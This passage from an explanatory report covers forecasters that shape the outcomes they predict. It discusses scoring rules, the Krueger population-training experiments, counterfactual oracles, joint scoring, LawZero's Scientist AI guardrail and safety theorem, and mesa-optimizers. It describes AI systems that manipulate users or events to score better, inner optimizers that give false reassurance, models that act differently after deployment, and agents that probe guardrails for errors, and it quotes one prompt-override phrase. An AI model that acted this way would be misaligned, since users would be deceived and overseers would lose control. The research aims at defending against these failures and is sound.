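The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecast has. Suppose raising the forecast by one percentage point never moves the true chance by more than $L$ points. With two outcomes and squared error, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound implies that the best-scoring forecast differs from the true chance by at most $L/2$. The petrol example has $L = 0.4$ and an error of 0.2, so it reaches the limit. At $L = 0.02$ the error would be at most one percentage point, which is probably too small to notice. Most single forecasts probably have about that much influence or less. The worry is about widely read forecasts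 and systems that make so many forecasts that small effects add up.

If the designers know a limit on $L$ and there are only two outcomes, they can choose a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every such rule rewards accuracy far more for some probabilities than for others. They imagine paying a human expert millions of dollars for precision near two thirds and a few cents for precision near one half. An AI model trained on such a rule might be very poor at judging an even chance. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and when influence is weak, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to $L$.

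They also ran simulations with five outcomes and random linear reactions. In the 948 runs that finished, the optimal forecast was on average 0.10 away from the resulting true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. Random reactions give the forecaster a lot of influence, so this figure is a poor guide to everyday forecasting, but it shows that large errors don't require a carefully built counterexample.

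Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, but constructed a simple class of rules that do deter it. Chan's model covers yes-or-no events, restricts how forecasts can affect them, and includes audits. This result is compatible with the impossibility results because they apply to a broader model, which allows any reaction within the limit $L$.

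### Whether training finds the incentive

None of this shows that a trained system would give the best-scoring forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues' results are about a forecaster that optimises its score while accounting for its own influence on the outcome. Ordinary training by prediction adjusts the weights to bring the forecast closer to what happened, without accounting for how a different forecast would have changed the outcome.

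In the petrol example, suppose the system starts by forecasting zero. Shortages then occur 20% of the time, so training pushes the forecast up towards 20%. A 20% forecast raises the shortage rate to 28%, a 28% forecast raises it to 31.2%, and the forecast eventually settles at one third. Training moves the system away from the best-scoring forecast and towards the honest one. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, a system that starts below 60% drifts to 10%, and one that starts above 60% drifts to 90%. A bank run may still happen, but that depends on where the system starts, and training hasn't selected the run for being easy to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues think such a system would probably be safer than one that optimises its influence. They also note that training may never settle and that a trained model may behave differently on new questions.

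Reinforcement learning on the same score can remove this protection, because it favours any forecast that scored well, whether by being accurate or by making the event easier to predict. A developer who published a language model's forecasts, waited for the events and used the scores as rewards would reward influence along with accuracy. Using old questions, whose answers the model can no longer affect, would avoid this during training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formally sets out a stricter version of this precaution, the consequence invariance of LawZero's Scientist AI.

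*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) has the clearest experiments on when a system starts to use its influence. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future data, such as when a news recommender drives away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the score. It is hidden if the learning method would not find that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training, and revealed if it would. A system may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, perhaps because its network is too small or it has had too little data.

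In one of their tests, a system predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. But if the system forecasts more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. A system can therefore give up some accuracy now to make its later task easier. Systems almost never did this under ordinary gradient training.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning learning systems, without changing the loss function. This method trains many copies in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with duplicates of the best-performing fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the systems now often learned to make the bad forecast that made the future easier to predict, because copies that happened to do so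 scored better later and were kept. More frequent replacement also made this more common.

Another test used a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. The training was myopic, meaning it counted only the immediate reward, so the agent should never have cooperated. Plain gradient training gave that result, but adding the population method often produced cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each move is worth, also produced cooperation without a population. This happened in three of five runs, and in those three the agent cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so cooperative moves tended to coincide with the rewards of earlier cooperation, and Q-learning attributed those rewards to the current move.

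The remaining experiment simulated a news recommender. Showing readers an article made them more interested in similar ones, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the mix of readers faster and shifted their interests further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. The experiment shows that the choice of training method can determine whether a system makes use of drift. It can't show how large the effect would be on a real platform, because the researchers built the possibility of drift into the simulation.

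A developer could set up this kind of selection without noticing. Suppose the hospital runs twenty forecasting models, each trained only on old records, and every quarter keeps those with the lowest error in live use. If one model's forecasts happen to make staff behave more predictably, the hospital will tend to keep it, although nobody has rewarded it for influencing staff.

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from its influence. This reduced the bad behaviour in the two simple tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in some small populations with very frequent replacement, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in the simulated recommender.

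A system could also come to influence what it predicts without selection among models. It might search through candidate forecasts and choose by expected score, or it might learn from historical data alone and then recognise, once deployed, that its answers affect the outcome. The Krueger experiments don't test either possibility.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a repair that should work even if the system is extremely intelligent and does maximise its score. They called it the counterfactual oracle. (They also proposed limiting an oracle to a short list of answers, which is a form of containment.)

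After the counterfactual oracle answers, a random device decides with some small probability to erase the answer before anyone reads it. An automatic system keeps a hidden copy, waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and its session ends, and only then do people read the answer. With $I_E = 1$ for an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

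$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where $o$ is the answer, $F$ is the quantity it predicts and $S$ is the scoring rule. The oracle can earn something only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing from the effect of its words on readers. Its best policy is to report the expected value of $F$ in a world where the answer stays secret.

The world in which nobody sees the forecast may be a poor guide to the real one. Suppose a petrol shortage has a 25% chance if nobody sees a forecast. The counterfactual oracle reports 25%, people read it, and the chance rises to 30%. Armstrong and O'Rourke ran a small experiment of this kind, in which a neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company on course to make 6 made 7.8 if a forecast of 6 was published. The network's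 error fell to zero for erased forecasts but stayed well above zero for published ones.

For warnings, though, people often want to know what would happen if the prediction stayed secret. A driver wants to hear about the crash that will happen if nobody brakes, and the manager wants to know how bad Saturday will be if she does nothing. Such a prediction can be useful because acting on it makes it false.

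The other drawbacks are practical. The automatic system has to be able to check the answer, and the oracle must have no way to tamper with it. To check a prediction about whether a treatment will work, the hospital has to try the treatment in the erased cases too, without having seen the prediction. The manager must also avoid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle expects her to do this, it will predict what happens when she reads the second oracle's answer, so its own answer will no longer be independent of her reactions. And since the oracle learns only from erasures, a 1% erasure rate would mean asking about 50,000 questions to get 500 training examples.

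A related idea is to ask the system directly how people would react to its output. Fornasiere and colleagues propose that Scientist AI's training should ask for the probability of an event if the system output $q$, for several values of $q$. They say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem.

### Making forecasters compete

Forecasts often change events by influencing a decision, and the decision-maker can then ask for a separate forecast for each option. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive-care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. No single forecast can be honest, because a forecast above 70% brings the extra care and lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 70% or less leaves the risk at 90%. Under squared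 error, the best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which withholds the care.

Asking for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, makes honesty possible again. The honest forecasts are a 20% risk with the care and 90% without it. But the forecaster can still influence the decision by what it says. If it is honest, the unit provides the care and the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it falsely claims a 95% risk with the care, the unit withholds the care, so that claim is never tested. Only the honest 90% forecast is scored, and the expected loss falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

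Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this difficulty is general. If a single forecaster is scored by a rule that treats all outcomes alike, and the user always takes the option that looks best, no such rule can guarantee that she gets the option she really prefers. The user could avoid this result by sometimes picking an option at random, but then the unit would have to withhold care from some patients whom it expects to die without it. She could also avoid it by rewarding the forecaster according to how good the outcome is for her, but then she would have to write down her objective and put it into the score.

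Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores sum to zero. With two forecasters,

$$S_1 = s(q_1, p) - s(q_2, p),$$

where $s$ is an ordinary strictly proper rule, applied only to the option that the user takes. Making the outcome easier to predict now gains a forecaster nothing, because it helps the rival by the same amount. The user considers only the most favourable forecast for each option and then takes the option that looks best.

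Suppose both forecasters falsely claim a 95% risk with extra care. The unit withholds the care, both correctly forecast a 90% risk without it, and each scores zero. If one of them instead reports the true risk with care, 20%, the unit provides the care, and under squared error the truthful forecaster beats the other by $0.75^2 \approx 0.56$ points on average. The shared lie is therefore not an equilibrium, a situation in which no forecaster could gain by changing its report alone. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the user takes her preferred option and the forecasts for that option are honest. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Forecasts for the other options can still be somewhat wrong.

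The main theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. The user also has to describe her options in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to visit for lunch without specifying the dish. A forecaster could then predict that he won't enjoy the meal, which might lead him to order something cheap that he doesn't enjoy. Adding the dish to each option prevents this but makes the list much longer. Hudson shows that the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, which helps if somebody can write the list.

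The experiments, described most fully in the preprint (Hudson, 2024), used small neural networks in a setting with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Hudson had the training calculation include the effect of each forecast on the user's choice, which ordinary training leaves out. Networks trained this way without competition became very accurate about whichever action the user took, because they steered her towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. Networks trained on the zero-sum score kept getting more accurate about all the actions, and the user's results kept improving. Hudson's proposed next step is to run tests in more complex environments, especially with real data.

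Hudson also took networks that had already learned to manipulate the user and tried to train them to stop. Removing the forecast's effect on the user's choice from the training calculation reduced the manipulation. Competition between two identical forecasts did about as well, while competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same network reduced it faster and further. Hudson concludes from the uniqueness proof that incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by accident. That holds for systems that take their own influence into account when optimising their score. For other systems, it is simpler to keep that influence out of the training signal, and joint scoring is most useful where developers can't do so or have already failed to.

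## Can training produce a predictor with no stake in outcomes?

With Scientist AI, the Montreal nonprofit LawZero is trying to keep a predictor's influence on the world out of its training altogether. LawZero's scientific director, Yoshua Bengio, and his colleagues first proposed the design in 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. That version had a world model, which generated theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which used the theories to answer questions. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a safety paper with a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to make such a system dangerous. The argument covers only the risk that the system develops hidden goals of its own, not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that someone builds on top of the system.

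The main component is now the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05. A language model instead computes probabilities for the next word. If people usually answer a question with a comforting falsehood, a good model of human text gives that falsehood a high probability, whereas the Predictor should give it a low one.

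### Separating facts from claims

Most training text is what somebody chose to write, which may be false or self-serving. LawZero wants to rewrite the text so that every record is true, a process it calls contextualization. A direct measurement, a program's output or a proved theorem is recorded as a fact. Everything else is recorded as a communication act, which states that a certain source said something at a certain time and place. One example in the safety paper is the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The society did say this, so the record is true, and the Predictor has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

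Fornasiere and colleagues consider what would happen if the internet filled with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would become more likely to say so, and every extra copy would make the error harder to fix. A model trained on contextualized text would mainly learn more about the people who make that claim.

The two formats also separate two questions that a language model tends to conflate. The hospital manager can ask how likely a triage program is to shorten waits, or how likely a consultant is to say that it would. LawZero also expects this formatting to stop the Predictor from imitating the goals expressed in human writing, because a threat or a plea for survival enters the data only as something that somebody wrote. An instruction to ignore all previous instructions would likewise enter as something that somebody typed.

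### Explaining what people say

Few facts about history, psychology or hospital management come from direct measurement, so the Predictor would get little practice at judging them if it learned only from verified records. LawZero addresses this with latent variables, which here are statements whose truth the data don't directly settle. Whenever the Predictor trains on a record of somebody claiming X, the training procedure must include "X is true" among the possible explanations for the claim and have the Predictor give it a probability. Other explanations might be that the speaker was mistaken or wanted to sell something.

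Suppose the Predictor initially assigns a 10% probability to the claim that a triage program shortens waits. The vendor makes this claim in its brochure, but it would have a 90% chance of doing so if the claim were true and an 85% chance if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the brochure raises the probability only to 10.5%. A positive result from an independent trial would raise it from 10% to 64% if the trial had an 80% chance of reporting a real benefit and a 5% chance of reporting one that didn't exist.

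A second network, the Explainer, proposes which latent statements to consider. The Predictor then estimates how likely each one is, and the system can average over several sets of explanations. Fornasiere and colleagues call the two parts the generator and the estimator, and argue that only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the estimator evaluates them properly. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy checker can use advice from a powerful but untrusted prover.

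Bengio and colleagues expect factual explanations to do better than explanations about who says what, because one fact can account for many statements. For example, a property of a compound can explain laboratory reports, patents and complaints in several languages. They list this expectation as an assumption. It is more plausible for chemistry than for subjects on which people mostly repeat one another, since a popular myth can also explain many statements.

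The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that an ideal reasoner would hold after seeing all the data:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

Here $y$ is the statement in question, $x$ is the context and $D_n$ is the contextualized dataset of $n$ records. The prior, $P_0$, gives some probability to every causal theory in a very broad class and is intended to favour theories with short descriptions. No computer could calculate $P_n$ exactly, so the Predictor, $Q$, approximates it. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective $J(Q)$ that is zero when $Q$ matches $P_n$ on every question and positive otherwise. They treat $P_n$ as the standard of honesty because it follows from the prior and the evidence, with no further step of deciding what to report. $P_n$ can still be wrong if the data are poor or the theories leave something out.

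They are most concerned about confident falsehoods. They prove that, with enough training, $Q$ will almost never assign more than 95% probability to a statement to which $P_n$ assigns less than 90%. The proof assumes that $Q$ approaches $P_n$ on the questions people ask, which is already most of the conclusion.

### When the system withholds an answer

An honest answer can still help someone make a poison. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing this figure, the scaffold gets estimates of how likely harm would be if the user saw it and if the user saw nothing. LawZero supposes that releasing the figure has a 30% chance of causing harm, which is far too high, so the system returns a symbol meaning "no prediction".

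The safety paper compares the two cases in log-odds, where $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If $H$ is the event that designers want to avoid, $c$ is the context and $q$ is the proposed answer, the guardrail withholds $q$ when

$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release } q) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{withhold } q) \ge \alpha.$$

Suppose the chance of harm is 30% if the system answers. If it would be 2% without the answer, the difference in log-odds is about 3.0. If the user already has a good recipe and the chance would be 29% anyway, the difference is only 0.05, and a threshold of $\alpha = 0.5$ would allow the answer. The rule counts only the danger that the answer adds. It is also sensitive to rare disasters, since raising a chance from one in a million to one in 100,000 adds 2.3, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.

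If 1,000 answers each added 0.005 to the log-odds, together they would raise a chance of one in 10,000 to about 1.5%, even though each answer passed the test. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, for the whole deployment. They assume that the ideal posterior with its guardrail would stay within this limit, and say designers need to check this for each use. The rule also assumes that giving no answer is the safe default. In an emergency department, withholding the probability that a patient has sepsis could kill the patient, and Bengio and colleagues say such settings need a separate analysis.

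The guardrail's objective, to avoid $H$, is in the scaffold, where people can read and change it. The Predictor only supplies the probabilities.

### Training that ignores consequences

The other half of the design is consequence invariance, the rule that training must never favour a Predictor for the effects of its deployed answers. The Predictor therefore learns from a fixed dataset. Developers can't use reinforcement learning on its live forecasts, or choose between saved versions of the network by how well they performed in use. A hospital that kept whichever forecasting models had the lowest live error would break this rule. Developers can use observations made after deployment only as ordinary records in the dataset for a later training run. The Predictor may still learn to predict the consequences of its answers, and the guardrail depends on this ability.

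However, the rule applies only to a single training run. Suppose a company trains a new Predictor every year and keeps whichever design has pleased its customers most. Each run could obey the rule while the company selected designs for their effects on customers. The safety theorem doesn't cover this kind of selection.

### Shuffling possible futures

To define consequence invariance formally, Bengio and colleagues consider the set of all possible histories of the world. A shuffle, $\sigma$, rearranges these histories without changing anyone's past or any prior probability. Swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow is a simple case. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

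$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

for every such shuffle. An objective is consequence-invariant if it gives a predictor and its shuffled version the same score, so that $J(Q) = J(\sigma Q)$. A training process is consequence-invariant if it also updates the two in the same way. Bengio and colleagues require invariance only of the objective and the training process, because a half-trained network will inevitably make lopsided errors.

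An objective that rewards accurate forecasts of the coin passes this test. One that adds a bonus whenever the deployed system's answers lead to heads fails it, because the bonus would go to the other predictor if heads and tails were swapped. Bengio and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, any objective fails if it scores one of two equally accurate predictors higher for bringing about a favoured outcome. They also prove that the ideal posterior is invariant, because it depends only on the prior and the past data, and a shuffle changes neither. Invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since a predictor that answers 50% to everything is also invariant.

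Their main example is a random walk. A marker starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time. The Predictor forecasts the chance of a step to the right, and the published forecast sets that chance, within limits of 25% and 75%. Any forecast within those limits is therefore correct. This means the Predictor could steer the marker to 5 without losing accuracy, by forecasting 75% when the marker is left of 5, 25% when it is right of 5, and 50% when it is at 5. In the long run, the marker would spend about 78% of its time within one step of 5.

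The relevant shuffle swaps left and right. Let $b(z) = Q(\text{right} \mid z) - \tfrac{1}{2}$ be the push to the right at position $z$. Invariance then requires

$$b(-z) = -b(z),$$

so the push at −3 must mirror the push at 3, and there can be no push at zero. The Predictor that steers to 5 pushes right at −3, at zero and at 3, so it isn't invariant.

But a Predictor that steers the marker to zero is invariant when left and right are swapped. It pushes right when the marker is to the left of zero and left when it is to the right, and it holds the marker as close to zero as the other Predictor holds it to 5. Bengio and colleagues point out that requiring invariance doesn't rule out steering to zero, because the swap leaves zero where it is. In their second example, the positions form a circle and the starting point is random. All positions are then equivalent, so invariance rules out steering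 to any of them.

The protection therefore depends on how many equally likely alternatives a harmful outcome could swap places with. An AI system disabling its own off switch has no obvious alternative of this kind, unlike a coin landing heads, which could equally have landed tails. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it. They also describe invariant training as a strong requirement that is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and they don't settle exactly how it relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences. The plain rule may be more useful in practice, because an auditor could read the training code and check that it uses no live results.

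### A bound on dangerous Predictors

Training always stops before $Q$ matches the ideal posterior, so the Predictor might underestimate harm in exactly the pattern that allows a disaster. The safety theorem is about how likely training is to produce such a Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$, calculated under the ideal posterior, by more than $A_{\text{safe}}$ compared with a system that never answers.

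Bengio and colleagues group Predictors into bands with nearly the same loss, meaning the same value of $J$. Before training, when the weights are random, some share of the Predictors in each band is dangerous. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest such share in any band. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on the factor by which training can raise the share within a band. Theorem 5.26 says that at every step of training,

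$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The proof is simple algebra. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over the bands can't exceed that bound.

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training can multiply that share by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training can multiply the share by a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. Bengio and colleagues say that neither the initial share nor the multiplier can be computed directly in practice, so the case for safety rests on their reasons for thinking that both are small.

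Bengio (2025) argued in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that dangerous Predictors should be rare, comparing them to winning strategies in Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player has to find about 100 good moves, random play succeeds with probability $0.01^{100} = 10^{-200}$. In a similar example from the safety paper, the Predictor is the guardrail for a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users over 100 exchanges each. To let this happen, the Predictor would have to underestimate harm 10,000 times. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

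Errors in neural networks are unlikely to be independent. A network that doesn't classify growing emotional dependence as harm will probably miss it in all 10,000 exchanges. If one network in 1,000 in some loss band makes this error, and the error is enough to let the harm through, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is at least 0.001 no matter how many exchanges the harm takes. A network can count as dangerous without having a plan, because the theorem's definition of danger covers mistakes as well as schemes.

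An appendix to the safety paper gives a more careful geometric argument. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with very many dimensions. Suppose there are a billion dimensions and a particular harm depends on 10,000 of them. If all directions are equally likely, those 10,000 account for one part in 100,000 of the squared error on average, and the chance that they account for twice as much is below $10^{-800}$. But training may not spread errors so evenly. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that harmful errors may no longer be rare if they tend to lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

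In a 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the guarantee as protection against anything that a randomly initialised network couldn't do without incredible luck. He added that not much evil can come from a network like that. This description makes the theorem sound stronger than it is. The theorem compares a trained Predictor with random networks *that have the same loss*. Late in training, networks with that loss predict the world very well, so they would be highly capable. They are also so rare that nobody could find one by sampling. The harmlessness of an ordinary random network is little evidence of what share of these low-loss networks is dangerous.

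The argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small relies on consequence invariance. Since no part of the training signal identifies dangerous Predictors, training could favour them only if danger happened to correlate with something that training responds to, such as gradient size. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether such features predict a stand-in for danger among networks with equal loss. If they do, $C_{\text{bad}}$ could be large. Researchers could also search for dangerous networks within a band, which would refute a low $R_{\text{shell}}$ if they found many but wouldn't confirm it if they found none.

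The main steps of the argument have different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved from the definitions |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$ | Proved, given that $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists |
| Confident falsehoods become very rare | Proved, given that $Q$ approaches the posterior |
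| Rewarding preferred outcomes breaks invariance | Argued informally |
| $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small | Argued, with a proof for evenly spread errors |
| $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small | Argued from the lack of a signal that favours danger |
| $Q$ approaches the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
| Statements keep their ordinary meanings inside the network | Assumed, with supporting arguments |
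| The ideal posterior is safe behind its guardrail | Assumed; designers must check each use |
| Nobody has chosen the data or the prior to steer the result | Assumed |

The same paper has a simpler result that does not depend on the claim about $C_{\text{bad}}$. With unlimited training, $Q$ approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior is behind its guardrail. But developers always stop training at some point, and this result does not guarantee that the system is safe when they do.

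### Hidden goals and unspoken knowledge

One objection is that training might produce an inner optimizer, a search process inside the network with its own goal. It could answer accurately for years and underestimate harm in a few crucial cases. Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem applies however the errors arise. The optimizer would still need a coordinated pattern of false reassurances. They argue that such patterns are rare within every band and that training never rewards them. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long plans harder.

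LawZero adds, correctly, that the objective directly penalises such errors, but the penalty may be tiny. Suppose 1% of the training weight goes to questions about harm and one in a million of those questions is crucial. Getting every crucial question wrong would then affect only one hundred-millionth of the training weight. So most of the protection has to come from dangerous Predictors being rare, and nobody has shown that they are for a realistic network.

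The network might also contain knowledge that never appears in its answers. AI safety researchers call the problem of extracting such knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". In the Scientist AI, the final answer depends on the probabilities of the Explainer's statements, so an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion makes the answer less accurate. Bengio and colleagues concede that this is only a partial solution, because knowledge the network can't put into words would stay hidden.

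Bengio argued in his 2025 talk that a partial solution is enough for safety. With enough data and computing power, the system might still report uncertainty about something it has learned, but people could trust its confident answers. A guardrail can then treat uncertainty as a reason to block. This works only if the system reports uncertainty when it fails to express what it has learned. If the network's internal activity identifies a new toxin but its output can't reflect this, the system may report the low risk that would be reasonable for an unfamiliar chemical, and the guardrail would release the answer.

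When an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named the meaning of the latent statements. A statement about harm could gradually come to mean something slightly different inside the network. He had arguments that this wouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule it out, and he suggested tests that compare the Predictor's use of language with an ordinary language model's.

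### A predictor that affects the world and never experiments

Critics of the 2025 proposal objected that a system that answered as though its words had no effect would describe a world other than the real one. To address this, the 2026 design has the Predictor estimate what would happen if the scaffold released a particular answer. If several answers would come true once published, the scaffold chooses among them by written rules. If designers had listed bank runs as harmful, for example, the scaffold could publish the 10% forecast rather than the 98% one, and auditors could see the rule behind the choice. Accuracy is the larger difficulty, because a fixed dataset contains little evidence about the influence of a system that nobody has deployed yet. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy cases in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the data.

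Another criticism is that a system that never acts can't learn what causes what. Two theories may fit the same hospital records and still disagree about what would happen if the hospital changed its triage rules. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the Scientist AI would average over two such theories and wouldn't seek an experiment to decide between them. The loss is probably smaller than the critics think, because the data include many past experiments and people can run new ones. But the loss does weaken LawZero's claim that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", since a system that chose its own experiments and learned from live results could plausibly become accurate sooner. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that, on a fixed dataset, the same training objective rewards both accuracy and honesty.

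### Who decides what counts as harm or as fact

The designers have to choose the harmful event $H$. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition good enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem. They think a rougher one is enough here, because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use $H$, and training never pushes the Predictor towards or away from it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the definition can be in ordinary language. Where the meaning of "harm" is unclear, the Predictor's probabilities should reflect several readings, and the system will probably refuse to answer.

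How cautious this is depends on how much weight the Predictor gives each reading. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of causing harm on a broad reading of "harm" and no chance on a narrow one. If the Predictor weights the two readings equally, it reports 20%. If it gives the broad reading a weight of only 1%, it reports 0.4%, and the guardrail may release the answer. The theorem also doesn't protect against a disaster that $H$ leaves out. LawZero describes the Predictor as neither a sycophant nor a schemer, but not a saint either, because it can predict whether an action would violate a moral principle without caring about the principle.

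Somebody also has to decide what counts as a fact. The safety paper defines a contextualized dataset but gives no algorithm for making one. Under LawZero's rule, only measurements, program outputs and proofs count as facts, while scientific theories count as claims. Yet LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, and the safety paper gives the Earth's orbit around the Sun. Both are true, but people inferred them from a great deal of evidence, so somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough to treat such a statement as a fact.

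Mistakes in this step could be worse than false statements in ordinary training text. The ideal posterior gives every statement recorded as fact a probability of 1, so no later evidence can correct an error. If a labelling program processed ten billion statements and wrongly marked one in 100,000 as a fact, the dataset would contain 100,000 false statements treated as certain. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and recommend checks on data quality.

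Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, suggested using existing language models to label the data, with some human oversight and only uncontroversial facts at first. Bengio replied that this was exactly the plan. It would be a practical way to start, but ordinary language models, whose hidden goals LawZero worries about, would then influence what the Predictor treats as certain.

### What LawZero has tested

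The safety paper's experiments are still mostly proposals. LawZero's *Research* page lists the 2025 proposal, the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues and one set of experiments, but no results from a trained Scientist AI Predictor. The list may be incomplete, since it also omits the safety paper. In the listed experiments, LawZero's researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion weights at one sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. One kind of disturbance imitated dropout, a technique that some developers use during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could notice that it is in training. Noticing this would help an inner optimizer to behave differently after deployment, but the experiments provide little evidence about whether the Scientist AI would contain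 one.

The first working versions may not satisfy the theorem's conditions. The safety paper says the Predictor should start from random weights, because an existing language model would bring its imitation of human goals with it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that small demonstrations might use fine-tuned existing models, and that the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to an early, "scrappy" system. He thought such a system would still be useful as a guardrail for other companies' agents. He also agreed that a monitor as capable as the agent it watches would roughly double the computation needed, though he thought a specialised guardrail could need less.

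A guardrail for someone else's agent also faces an opponent who looks for its mistakes. The theorem doesn't cover this threat, because it only bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful proposal in a million, an agent that tries ten million would get about ten through on average. Bengio called the fully adversarial case "hopeless" because no guardrail will ever be perfect. He wants developers to train the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent never learns to exploit questions the guardrail answers unreliably.

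## Can goals form inside a predictor anyway?

LawZero's case for a predictor without goals is mostly theoretical, but language models provide some evidence because they start out as predictors of text. A goal could get into such a system in several ways. Training might produce a search process inside the network that has its own aim. A network with no aim of its own might still write the words of a character who has one. A very general predictor might also give weight to the possibility that somebody is manipulating its data. Developers train most models further after the prediction stage, which can add more goals.

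### A search process inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer by this definition, because it searches through possible weights, but most trained networks are not. An ordinary image classifier is like a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because somebody designed it well, not because it searches for ways to do so. A trained network that does run a search is called an inner optimizer, or mesa-optimizer in the paper's terms. Its objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training. That objective may fit the training objective only on the training examples, as happened with the agent that gathered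 keys and ignored the chests.

The 2019 paper has a toy model of when training would favour a network that searches. It measures selection in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose training can supply $P$ bits, and the tasks come in $N$ varieties that each need a completely different strategy. Producing a network that can do $x$ bits of searching when it meets a task uses up $f(x)$ of the supply. Training spreads the rest over all the varieties, so the total selection applied to each task is

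$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

If each bit of search ability takes 50 bits to produce, this equals $P/N + x(1 - 50/N)$. Search then helps only if there are more than 50 varieties of task. A game like tic-tac-toe needs only a few fixed rules, but text from the internet covers an enormous variety of situations, so this model suggests that a language model is a likely place for search to appear.

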